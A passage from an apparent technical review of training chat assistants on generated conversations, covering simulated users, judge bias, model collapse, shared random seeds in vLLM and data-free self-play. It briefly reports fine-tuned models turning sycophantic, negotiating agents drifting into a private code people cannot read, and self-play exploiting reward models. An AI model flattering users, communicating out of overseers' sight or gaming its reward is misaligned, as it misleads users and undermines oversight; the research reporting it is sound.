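Two models improved and one got much worse. The two 8-billion-parameter models share an architecture but had opposite results, so a dataset's effect can depend heavily on a model's earlier training. If the researchers had tested only one of these two, they could have concluded either that the mixture was very helpful or that it was harmful.

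Even the successes were incomplete. The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model ended only 0.5% of its consultations on its own, compared with 51% for Llama. Its ratings from an LLM judge, GLM-4-9B, rose slightly for clinical logic but fell slightly for coherence, relevance, informativeness and fluency. GLM-4-9B had also filtered the generated conversations, and medical experts had rated a sample of those conversations well below real ones.

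Li and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the 256 real consultations alone or on the generated ones alone. Their results therefore can't show what the generated consultations added to the real ones, or whether so few real ones made any difference.

Researchers can replace human conversations in the training data with generated ones while keeping the total fixed, which tests whether the two are interchangeable. They can also keep every human conversation and add generated ones, which is the choice a hospital with 256 recordings faces. The results may differ, because adding a generated conversation can improve a model even if a human conversation would have improved it more.

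In separate runs, Graf and colleagues added 10,000 and 20,000 conversations to their original data. In preference tuning, the larger addition raised the "own replies" score from 40.9 to 44.2 with almost no change in the single-turn scores. In supervised fine-tuning, it raised the score only from 41.9 to 42.7. Because the original data contained few long conversations, these results don't indicate what proportion would suit a developer who already has many.

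### Training against a simulated user

An assistant can also learn while it talks to a simulated user, without imitating stored conversations. Researchers can then change the simulated user and keep everything else the same.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as an assistant using simulated users, then tested the resulting assistants with people. In each training run, the model held about 100,000 conversations of up to five turns with a simulated user. Two LLM judges scored each conversation, and the average of their scores was the reward for reinforcement learning.

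All four simulated users came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were role-players that followed a prompt. The simplest wrote every user message itself, another began with a real first message from WildChat, and another received a persona, such as an impatient user. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth on human messages from WildChat, and its training conversations also began with real first messages. Even the simplest role-player received goals summarised from real conversations, so the simulated users differed more in behaviour than in goals.

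The table compares the assistants on WildBench, a test made from other WildChat conversations, and in conversations with two of the simulated users. The last column shows how often people preferred each assistant to the untrained one, counting a tie as half a win.

| Simulated user in training | WildBench wins against untrained assistant | Score with simplest role-player | Score with WildChat-trained user | Preferred by people |
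|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Simplest role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real first messages | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 | Not tested |
| Role-player with personas | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 | Not tested |
| Trained on WildChat | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training the assistant with the simplest role-player raised its score with that role-player by 20 points, but people did not clearly prefer it to the untrained assistant. Testing it only with its training partner would therefore have overstated the improvement for real users. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator did better with people, who also preferred it to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

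WildBench gives the WildChat simulator an advantage because both come from the same source, so the study with people is stronger evidence. Each of its 283 participants received a random type of writing task, such as a blog post or personal statement, and chose a subject from a list. They saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns, and each conversation continued from the reply they preferred.

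The result may not apply equally to other tasks. On WildBench, the WildChat simulator's advantage over the simplest role-player was largest for creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and was not statistically significant for mathematics or coding. People compared the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator only with the one trained with the simplest role-player. Part of that assistant's advantage may have come from the real first messages, although on WildBench it also won 60.0% of comparisons against the assistant trained with a role-player that had them.

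Using a larger role-player did not clearly help. Replacing the persona role-player's model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised the assistant's WildBench win rate from 61.3% to 63.3%. With simulators trained on human messages from WildChat, the win rate was 67.9% at 7 billion parameters and 75.0% at 32 billion, so in this experiment training on human messages helped more than using a larger role-player.

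In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate simulated user. They first trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write people's next messages in real conversations. They then taught it to reason privately before writing, using a dataset in which people had explained why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as keeping a requirement hidden or changing the goal halfway through.

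One agent trained with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5, using the same form of reinforcement learning. Both were then tested on eight kinds of task with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The MIMESIS-trained agent averaged 29.5 and the GPT-5.5-trained agent 26.1. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, including with GPT-5.6, where one might expect training with GPT-5.5 to help most.

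The private reasoning also made a kind of coaching possible. After a conversation, another model reads an agent's reply, the simulated user's private reasoning and its next message, then writes a note on how the agent could improve. The program calculates how likely the agent would have been to write each word of its original reply with the note and without it. Training then reinforces each word with the weight

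σ(β × [log *p*(word with note) − log *p*(word without note)]),

where β sets the sensitivity and σ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. Words that fit the note get more reinforcement. This raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1.

Phan and colleagues did not test the trained agents with people. Success with nine unfamiliar simulators is better evidence that the agents would work with people than success with their training partner. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant that did best across simulators was also the one people preferred, but the study tested only three assistants with people, which is too few to show that rankings from simulators generally match people's preferences.

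### Separating the data from everything else

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect the results:

| Study | Amounts compared | Writer of the generated replies | Evaluator | Data most like the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Equal | OPT-30B | People | Neither, in live chats |
| Padovani and colleagues | Equal | Llama-3.2-3B | Program comparing probabilities | Human |
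| Lv and colleagues | Equal | An assistant with tools | LLM judge | Generated |
| Graf and colleagues | Equal, but no human set | GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B | Mainly GPT-4.1 | Generated with independent messages |
| Li and colleagues | One mixture | Qwen3-32B | Automatic measures and LLM judge | Generated |
| Suh and colleagues | Same training procedure | The assistant itself | People and LLM judges | WildChat, on WildBench |
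| Phan and colleagues | Same training procedure | The agent itself | Task scores | Neither, with new simulators |

A small model trained to imitate a larger model's replies may improve because its teacher is better, whatever the conversations are like. This probably isn't the main reason for Graf and colleagues' result. A better teacher should also improve answers to single requests, but the supervised model's score for those rose only from 23.9 to at most 25.6, while its score late in a conversation more than doubled. Suh and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by training the assistant on its own replies, though larger models still scored them.

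Scores can also be biased when the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. GPT-4.1 wrote user messages and some of the replies for Graf and colleagues' training data, then judged the trained models. A preference for its own style could have raised the trained models' scores. Lv and colleagues checked for a similar problem by scoring another model they had trained, MiMo-V2-Flash, with two unrelated judges. The gain was 15.7 percentage points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 15.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

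Changing the simulated user had a larger effect than changing the judge. When GPT-5.5 replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user, the score of an untrained Claude Opus 4.6 assistant fell from 88.2% to 79.7%. The models that Lv and colleagues trained also did worse relative to their original versions on response quality and tool use, although the overall ranking stayed the same.

Human evaluators avoid these problems but can reward the wrong things. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on preferences that people had expressed in their own conversations with chatbots. Two years later, 530 of those people returned and preferred the fine-tuned models to the original. But the fine-tuned models were wordier and more sycophantic, and did more to build a relationship with the user. People may like these traits in a short test but be worse off with them over months of use, whether the assistant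 learned them from human conversations or generated ones.

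## What happens when models are trained repeatedly on their own output

A developer can use an assistant fine-tuned on self-play to write new conversations, train it on those, and repeat. Researchers call each round a generation. Errors that hardly matter after one generation can add up over many, which is how model collapse happens. Nearly all of the theory and experiments concern numbers, images or ordinary prose, so applying them to dialogue takes some inference.

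### A die that loses a face

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) explain the mechanism with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match those rolls. The 2 now has a probability of zero, so neither the reweighted die nor any later die made from its rolls can show a 2.

Such a loss is likely. In ten rolls, a given face fails to appear about 16% of the time, since (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16, and at least one of the six is missing about 73% of the time. A face that disappears never returns, so repeating the process eventually leaves only one. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, point out that each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. A fair die is therefore as likely to end up showing only 1s as only 6s.

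Rare outcomes are the most likely to be lost. Suppose one in 1,000 of a shop's customers mixes two languages in a message, and a developer generates 1,000 conversations from a perfect model of those customers. There is a 37% chance that none of the conversations includes such a customer. A larger sample delays the loss but doesn't rule it out.

Unlike the die, a language model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, and it retains much of what it learned before fine-tuning. It could still produce a bilingual customer after training on data without one, though probably less often.

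### How the spread shrinks

The same thing happens to quantities that vary continuously. Suppose that some feature of customers' messages follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². In each generation, a program draws *n* samples, fits a new normal distribution to them and draws the next samples from that. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean, x̄:

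*s*² = (1/*n*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)²

This estimate is too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. For any set of samples,

Σ(*x*ᵢ − μ)² = Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)² + *n*(x̄ − μ)².

The left side has an expected value of *n*σ². The last term has an expected value of σ², since the mean of *n* samples has a variance of σ²/*n*. That leaves (*n* − 1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by *n* gives

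E[*s*²] = (1 − 1/*n*)σ².

Each generation multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after *t* generations it is (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗσ². With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 10,000 samples, about 99% remains.

Statisticians often correct the bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues use this correction and prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant because a few runs with very large variances offset the many whose variance shrinks. With 100 samples per generation, about half of all runs would have less than 36% of their original variance after 100 generations.

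### The founding experiment

Real models have sources of error besides limited samples. A neural network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best fit. To see the combined effect, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

They first fine-tuned the model on the real articles. That model then wrote the next 64 tokens for every 64-token passage in the collection, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. Each later model was trained on the previous model's dataset and wrote a new one, for up to nine generations. In one version, the researchers kept none of the original data after the first model, while in the other they added a random 10% of it back in every generation. They ran each version five times.

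Models trained without original data became worse at predicting real text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe perplexity as levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When training included 10% of the original data, predictions worsened only slightly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The generated text became more predictable overall, but each generation also produced more of the strange sequences that the first model would rarely have written. Penalising repetition did not help and doubled the perplexity.

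The experiment differs from the die in two ways. First, the models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing at random. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, note that such methods over-represent typical text even if the model is perfect. Some of the loss may therefore come from beam search rather than repeated sampling. Second, every generated passage continued a passage of human writing, so even the version with "no original data" had human prompts in every generation.

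### Replacing the data or adding to it

A developer can add a model's output to the old training data instead of replacing that data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so the "real" data was itself synthetic. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained either on that collection alone or on all the data so far, including the original stories.

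When new data replaced old, the error on the original kind of story rose with each generation, and an eighth-generation model wrote about "Grandma's possibilitant". When data accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more training data, so the researchers tested entirely new datasets as large as the accumulated ones. Models trained on these still got worse, though more slowly.

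They explain the difference with linear regression. The true relationship is *y* = *x*·*w* plus random noise with variance σ², where *x* contains *d* numbers. Each model learns from *T* examples. The first uses real values of *y*, and each later model uses its predecessor's predictions plus fresh noise.

If new data replaces old, each model starts from its predecessor's mistakes and adds an equally large fitting error of its own. If data accumulates, the model in generation *k* learns from *k* equal blocks. Fitting the first *k* − 1 blocks would reproduce the previous model, and the values in the new block are also centred on that model's predictions. Only the new noise pulls the fit away, and it affects just one block in *k*:

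ŵₖ = ŵₖ₋₁ + *e*ₖ/*k*,

where *e*ₖ is the error that the new noise would cause on its own. The test error depends on the square of this, so generation *k* adds only 1/*k*² as much as the first. After *t* generations, the expected test error is

- replacing: *C* × *t*
- accumulating: *C* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²), which never exceeds *C* × π²/6

with *C* = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1). The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's:

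| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever larger generated sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The result assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, and that *T* is at least *d* + 2. It also assumes that every generation reuses the same inputs, so errors can appear only in the answers.

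In this calculation, the error stays bounded, but accumulated synthetic data never produces a better model than the first one. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes earlier work in which accumulation gave a worse final model than real data alone, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persisted even when real and synthetic data were mixed. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly under accumulation, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

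Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested a case between the two. At each of six stages, they added an equal amount of new human text and had the latest model regenerate all the earlier text. The human share fell from 100% to about 15%. Because this procedure overwrites old human text, it lacks the main protection that accumulation offers. With fewer than six stages, they could not reliably observe collapse. They delayed collapse by changing the training loss to ignore any token to which the model already assigned a high probability, for instance above 0.9. By their measure, they could then train models on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse.

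### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Some are based on error on real data, and they differ on whether any increase counts or whether the increase must be catastrophic or unbounded. Others are based on changes in what the model generates, such as a loss of variance, the disappearance of rare content, or the appearance of content that real data would never contain. One applies when extra data stops helping as much as it should.

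Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result counts as collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the plateau as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

Even the Gaussian example depends on the definition. If the program divides by *n* − 1 when it estimates the variance, the expected variance stays constant, so the mean keeps moving by the same average squared amount and its expected squared distance from the true mean grows without limit. If it divides by *n*, the steps shrink along with the variance, and the expected squared distance levels off at σ².

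| Case | Error rises | Error rises without limit | Variance vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, dividing by *n* − 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian, dividing by *n* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regression, replacing data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regression, accumulating data | Yes | No | No |

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions rely on unrealistic conditions, especially deleting all earlier data, but they take the loss of rare content seriously. In conversational data, customers with unusual problems could disappear from an assistant's training data, reducing its coverage, while the assistant's average error stays almost level.

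### Filtering between generations

Accumulation limits the damage, but a developer retrains a model to make it better. For that, something has to add information in each generation, and a filter can do so. (This literature usually calls it a verifier.)

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) first showed in *Beyond Model Collapse* that a weak model can generate much better data than it can select. They trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a task with a checkable answer. Its single best guess was within 1% of the correct answer 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was that close only 19.2% of the time.

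They then calculated how good a filter has to be. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the generated answers are wrong, and that the filter keeps a fraction φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered set if (1 − *p*)φ > *p*ψ, which is the same as

*p* < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

With no filter, ψ equals φ and the limit is 50% wrong answers. A filter that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the limit to 75%. In the theory, a model trained on unlimited data is perfectly accurate below the limit and always wrong above it.

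That sharp switch occurs because the model is a classifier with two possible answers, and it learns whichever answer the data supports more often. An assistant that samples its replies would probably repeat a fault about as often as it appeared in the training data, so having more good replies than bad ones is not enough for dialogue.

Feng and colleagues also tested filters in practice, over a single round of retraining. On the eigenvalue task, training on 10 million unfiltered answers produced a worse model than the one that generated them, which had learned from only 200,000 examples. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. On news summaries written by Llama 2, the best filter kept those that shared the most words with human-written summaries. Training on the best eighth gave better results than training on all the human summaries. Filtering with the more capable Llama 3 worked about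 as well as choosing at random. Llama 2 was a better filter for its own summaries, perhaps because it selected ones that were easy to learn from.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied how an imperfect filter affects a model over many rounds of training. In their version of linear regression, the filter has a built-in estimate of the correct answer and accepts any example close enough to it. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges to that estimate, even if it is wrong. A stricter filter makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

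An invented example shows why early progress can mislead. Suppose customers are best served by 100-word replies, an assistant's replies start at an average of 140 words, and an LLM judge gives its highest scores to 90-word replies. If each generation halves the gap to 90, the average falls to 115, 102.5, about 96 and about 93 words, and then approaches 90. The replies improve for two generations and then get worse as they become too short, while the judge's scores rise throughout.

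Yi and colleagues found early gains followed by a plateau in two practical tests. In one, they trained a model on only 500 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered images. The final model scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. Weaker filters led to an earlier plateau or made the images worse. The researchers selected the best 10% for each digit separately because the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated, the same problem that quotas address in filtering conversations. The filter still tended to reject less common ways of writing a digit.

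The other test ran for 15 rounds on news summaries. Scores rose and then levelled off with a filter, but fluctuated around the starting level without one. The model summarised real news articles in every round, which may have kept it stable.

In all the most successful cases, the filter had information that the generator lacked. The best digit filter was trained on 60,000 real images, the news summary filters compared the generated summaries with human-written ones, and the eigenvalue filter had the correct answers. A self-play method that relies on such a filter moves the human contribution from the training examples to the filter, or replaces it with a program that can check the answer.

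### When the random numbers repeat

Theory predicts that collapse is usually gradual, but language models in some experiments repeated phrases within a few generations. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one form of rapid collapse to the software that generates the text.

They used vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose each token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides the token's probability by its number, and picks the token with the largest result. A small number therefore helps a token win. If a token has probability *p* and its number is *x*, its chance of winning is

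exp(−*x*(1 − *p*)/*p*).

Averaged over all possible values of *x*, this equals *p*, so the method is exact for a single request. But a developer who uses one random seed for a whole batch, perhaps to make the results reproducible, gives every request the same numbers at the same position. If a token with a probability of 20% is assigned 0.05, it has an 82% chance of being chosen in every text where it has that probability. Unrelated texts then use the same words at the same positions, and fine-tuning on those texts makes the words more likely. If the token's probability rises to 50% and the same seed assigns it 0.05 again, its chance of being chosen rises to 95%.

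Liu and Han tested this with eight base models of 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 short openings from Wikipedia articles. A filter kept 2,100 of the results, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. They measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that were unique across 800 of the texts. For two of the models, they tried every combination of sharing and repeating random seeds:

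| Random seed | Shared by the batch | Repeated each generation | StableLM-2-1.6B, start → generation 3 | StableLM-3B, start → generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | Yes | Yes | 0.98 → 0.15 | 0.98 → 0.05 |
| New one each generation | Yes | No | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| One per request, reused | No | Yes | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| One per request, always new | No | No | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

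Rapid collapse required both sharing and repetition. With a single random seed for everything, seven of the eight models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 by the third generation. With separate seeds, the same seven stayed at 0.98 or above. The eighth, SmolLM2-1.7B, hardly changed in either case.

Some of the damage from a shared random seed remains after requests stop sharing it. When Liu and Han took the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B weights and gave every request its own seed, diversity recovered to 0.82, but a phrase that had appeared in every text still opened 46% of them. Changing the shared seed each generation is only a partial remedy, because requests in the same batch still share random draws. In longer runs that did this, one phrase reached 15% of StableLM-3B's texts and another reached 30% of Minitron-4B's by the eighth generation. The full remedy is to give each request its own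 seed.

The result casts doubt on experiments that reused one random seed across a batch when measuring how fast diversity disappears. Liu and Han found a related fault in a study by Kazdan and colleagues, which sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with the same random seeds. In one released dataset, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han did not determine how much this affected the study's conclusions, and they did not check any other published pipelines.

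Some other findings are unaffected by repeated random seeds. The die, the Gaussian and the regression results assume fresh, independent draws. The founding experiment used beam search, which normally draws no random numbers, so a repeated seed can't explain its repetitive text. Feng and colleagues' filtered summaries and Yi and colleagues' 15 rounds of summaries came from greedy decoding, which doesn't draw any either. The TinyStories models sampled at random, so it would be worth checking how the seeds were set in their replacement runs.

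Slower changes remained when Liu and Han used separate random seeds. Five of the eight models drifted gradually, and the perplexity of their texts, measured by another model, rose by about 33% to 100% in three generations. At a temperature of 0.7, StableLM-2-1.6B's diversity fell from 0.99 to 0.92 over six generations even with separate seeds. Reusing a shared seed made little difference at that temperature.

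The other three models became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high. By the third generation, 93% of Granite-3.3-2B's texts contained long runs of symbols, yet 99.6% of its four-word sequences were unique. Two Qwen models began producing lists of words and switching between languages. Nonsense scores well on the share of unique four-word sequences and on the Vendi score, but perplexity and a comparison of text embeddings revealed the problem.

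Liu and Han ran most of their conditions only once, and all the conditions used small base models, Wikipedia openings and the same version of vLLM. Repeating a run changed the score by at most 0.017, so the contrast between 0.15 and nearly 1 is far too large to be noise. How quickly a large chat model would collapse under the same conditions is unknown.

### From prose to conversations

Sharing one random seed across requests could do more harm in self-play, where a program that generates conversations turn by turn usually sends each message as a separate request. The same random draws then repeat at every turn of every conversation, for both speakers, even before any model is retrained. Even at a temperature of 0.7, where Liu and Han saw no rapid collapse, 6.8% of the first texts generated with a shared seed began with the same three words as another text, compared with 0.9% when each text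 had its own seed. A developer might wrongly attribute these repeated openings to the model itself.

The inputs are another important difference. In most of these experiments, people supplied part of the data in every generation: Wikipedia passages for the founding experiment and for Liu and Han, news articles for the summaries. The regression result keeps its inputs fixed. In self-play, a model writes both the customer's questions and the assistant's answers, so both can become less diverse.

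Small losses of variety also compound over a conversation. Suppose an awkward conversation needs three unusual choices in a row, each with a probability of 20%. It occurs 0.8% of the time. If each probability falls by a quarter, to 15%, it occurs only 0.34% of the time, so more than half of these conversations disappear.

The risk of collapse depends on which of the two agents retrains. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if all of that data traces back to stable sources, but it collapses if data from an unstable source can reach it, even through other models. An assistant and a simulated user that retrain only on each other's conversations would have no stable source. The simulated user would be stable if it were kept fixed or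 retrained on fresh human logs. However, a fixed simulated user can still be unrealistic, and the assistant would adapt to its faults.

Keeping the original human conversations in every training set is the best-supported precaution. A developer without users can at least keep the human-written seeds, such as first messages from WildChat, and start every conversation from them. This only protects the openings, because models still write the rest of each conversation.

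Few experiments have followed conversations through several generations. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list regression, text generation and image synthesis as the settings where researchers have observed collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) ran ten generations with two 7-billion-parameter models, but on passages of prose rather than conversations. Ulmer and colleagues made only a tentative attempt at repeated rounds of self-talk. Reinforcement-learning loops differ because a reward guides each round.

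*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) comes closer. Its method produces new instructions in each generation, so the questions change as well as the answers. It obtains a verified answer for each instruction and trains a fresh copy of the base model on all the data accumulated so far. But each example is a single instruction with its answer, so no simulated user responds to the assistant.

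## Learning with no human conversations at all

Some methods try to solve the cold-start problem without any stored conversations. One agent invents tasks or plays the user, another responds, and one or both are updated using a reward as they go. The agents can produce new conversations indefinitely, at whatever difficulty the learner needs. But unless something connects the training to real people, the agents can get better at a kind of exchange that no person would recognise or want.

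### When the reward ignores the language

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to divide books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own secret values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and scored the value of whatever it received. If the agents reached no deal, or recorded different deals, both scored zero. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they had it negotiate with a copy of itself and used reinforcement learning to favour messages that led to high scores.

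When both agents were updated, their language drifted away from human language, probably because the reward depended only on the deal. Training could therefore reinforce a message that led to a good deal even if no person could understand it. Suppose one agent writes "ball ball hat", and the other happens to read this as a claim to two balls and a hat. If the deal scores well, training reinforces both the phrase and that reading. After many such accidents, the agents could have a private code.

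Lewis and colleagues used two remedies. They froze the partner, which had learned only from human negotiations, so the learner had to stay intelligible to it. They also followed every four reward updates with one update on the human dialogues. With both remedies, the learner's perplexity on human messages rose only slightly, from 5.47 to 5.86. Many later methods instead penalise the learner for moving too far from a frozen copy of the starting model.

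The frozen partner kept the language human but did not behave like a person. The trained agent outscored it by 7.1 points to 4.2 but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. The agent often rephrased the same demand at every turn, and many people chose to score zero rather than give in. Only 67.3% of its negotiations with people ended in a deal, compared with 76.5% for the agent trained only to imitate, which also scored higher with people, at 4.7 points.

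### Language Self-Play

The recent wave of methods without stored data began with tasks that software can check. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes tasks and solves them, with an environment supplying the feedback. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, extended the idea to open-ended requests, using Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Each round has four steps:

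1. Given a special prompt, the model acts as the challenger and writes a batch of requests.
2. Without that prompt, the same model acts as the solver and writes several answers to each request.
3. A reward model scores every answer.
4. Training favours answers that score above the average for their request, and requests whose answers score below the average for the batch.

If *R*(*q*, *a*) is the score of answer *a* to request *q*, *V*(*q*) is the average score for that request and *V* is the average over all requests, then the solver's credit is *R*(*q*, *a*) − *V*(*q*) and the challenger's is *V* − *V*(*q*). An invented batch of two requests, with *V* = 0.55, shows how this works:

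| Request | Scores of two answers | Average | Solver's credit | Challenger's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to descale a kettle | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1, −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Write a complaint in rhyme | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2, −0.2 | +0.25 |

The challenger therefore learns to write requests that the solver handles badly. After 500 rounds it wrote a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones, and after 1,500 a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

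A penalty for moving away from the original model discourages the challenger from writing meaningless text. In some runs, the exchange still degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score, in which a frozen copy of the original model gives up to seven points for features such as a clear request and a helpful answer. Both the challenger and the solver receive these points, so the challenger gains most from requests that are difficult but still make sense.

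GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions. The original model would win a third of comparisons with itself, because wins, ties and losses would be equally common. Self-play raised the win rate to 40.6% with the quality score and 40.1% without it, roughly matching the 40.9% from reinforcement learning on stored instructions from the Alpaca dataset. But an OpenAI model wrote most of the Alpaca instructions, so this was not a comparison with human conversations.

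Self-play also helped as a second stage after training on Alpaca. It raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1% with the quality score but lowered it to 40.0% without the score. The largest gain was on Vicuna, a group of open-ended questions, from 28.7% to 46.3%. Results got worse on Koala, a group of requests typical of chatbot users. The researchers suspect the challenger's structured, orderly requests caused this.

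### Why the reward model sets a limit

The formula for the solver's credit shows how the reward model limits learning. If the reward model gives every answer to a request the same score, each answer's credit is zero and the solver learns nothing from that request, even if only one answer is right. If it scores a wrong answer highest, training reinforces the mistake.

One published exchange shows the kind of mistake a reward model would have to detect. The challenger generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres, and the solver gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is about 11 times. If the reward model scores both figures equally, training won't correct the solver's error, however many requests the challenger generates.

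A rising score may not reflect better answers. With the earlier reward model, scores improved during training but results on AlpacaEval did not. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that when no program can check the answers, performance is limited by how well the reward model judges them. The reward model also learns from preference data, so the method is "data-free" only in the sense that it uses no stored requests, and humans still influence it. The method also produces only single requests with single answers, so the solver never responds to a user's reaction.

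### Service calls with a simulated user

In *SEAD*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to call restaurant owners and persuade them to join a promotion. They gave it a standard operating procedure, a description of the goal and a set of user profiles, but no transcripts to imitate. Each profile combines one of 120 settings of the owner's starting cooperation, emotion and trust with habits such as asking whether the caller is an AI. They extracted these habits from more than 100,000 real dialogues, so a company with no past calls could not fully copy the method.

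For each call, a program chooses a profile and a language model plays the owner. The owner's cooperation, emotion and trust change with what the assistant does. The call ends when the owner agrees or refuses, or after 15 turns. The assistant receives a reward of 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise.

The program adjusts the difficulty by choosing profiles according to the assistant's record with them. If the assistant succeeds with a profile in a fraction *c* of calls, the program selects that profile with a probability proportional to

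1 − |*c* − 0.5|.

Profiles with a success rate near 50% are the most useful because training compares successful calls with failed ones. If every call succeeds or every call fails, there is nothing to compare. The published formula gives these profiles only a mild preference, though. A profile at 50% has a weight of 1, and one at 0% still has a weight of 0.5.

Dai and colleagues adapt only the choice of profile and keep the model that plays the owner fixed, because the simulated owner decides the result directly. If it were also trained to keep the assistant's success rate near 50%, it could reach that target by accepting half the calls and refusing the rest, whatever the assistant said. The reward would then contain no information about which replies were persuasive. This kind of training works in mathematics because a challenger can write a harder problem but can't make a correct answer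 wrong.

Their tests support this decision:

| Version of the 14-billion-parameter assistant | Calls ending in agreement |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% |
| Trained together with the simulated owner | 35.2% |
| Trained with a fixed owner, without profile sampling | 47.7% |
| With profile sampling added | 50.2% |
| With difficulty adjustment added | 52.0% |

Training both sides made the assistant worse, and GPT-5.1 rated how human the simulated owner seemed at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for the full method. Keeping the owner fixed added 12.5 points. Adjusting the difficulty added 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

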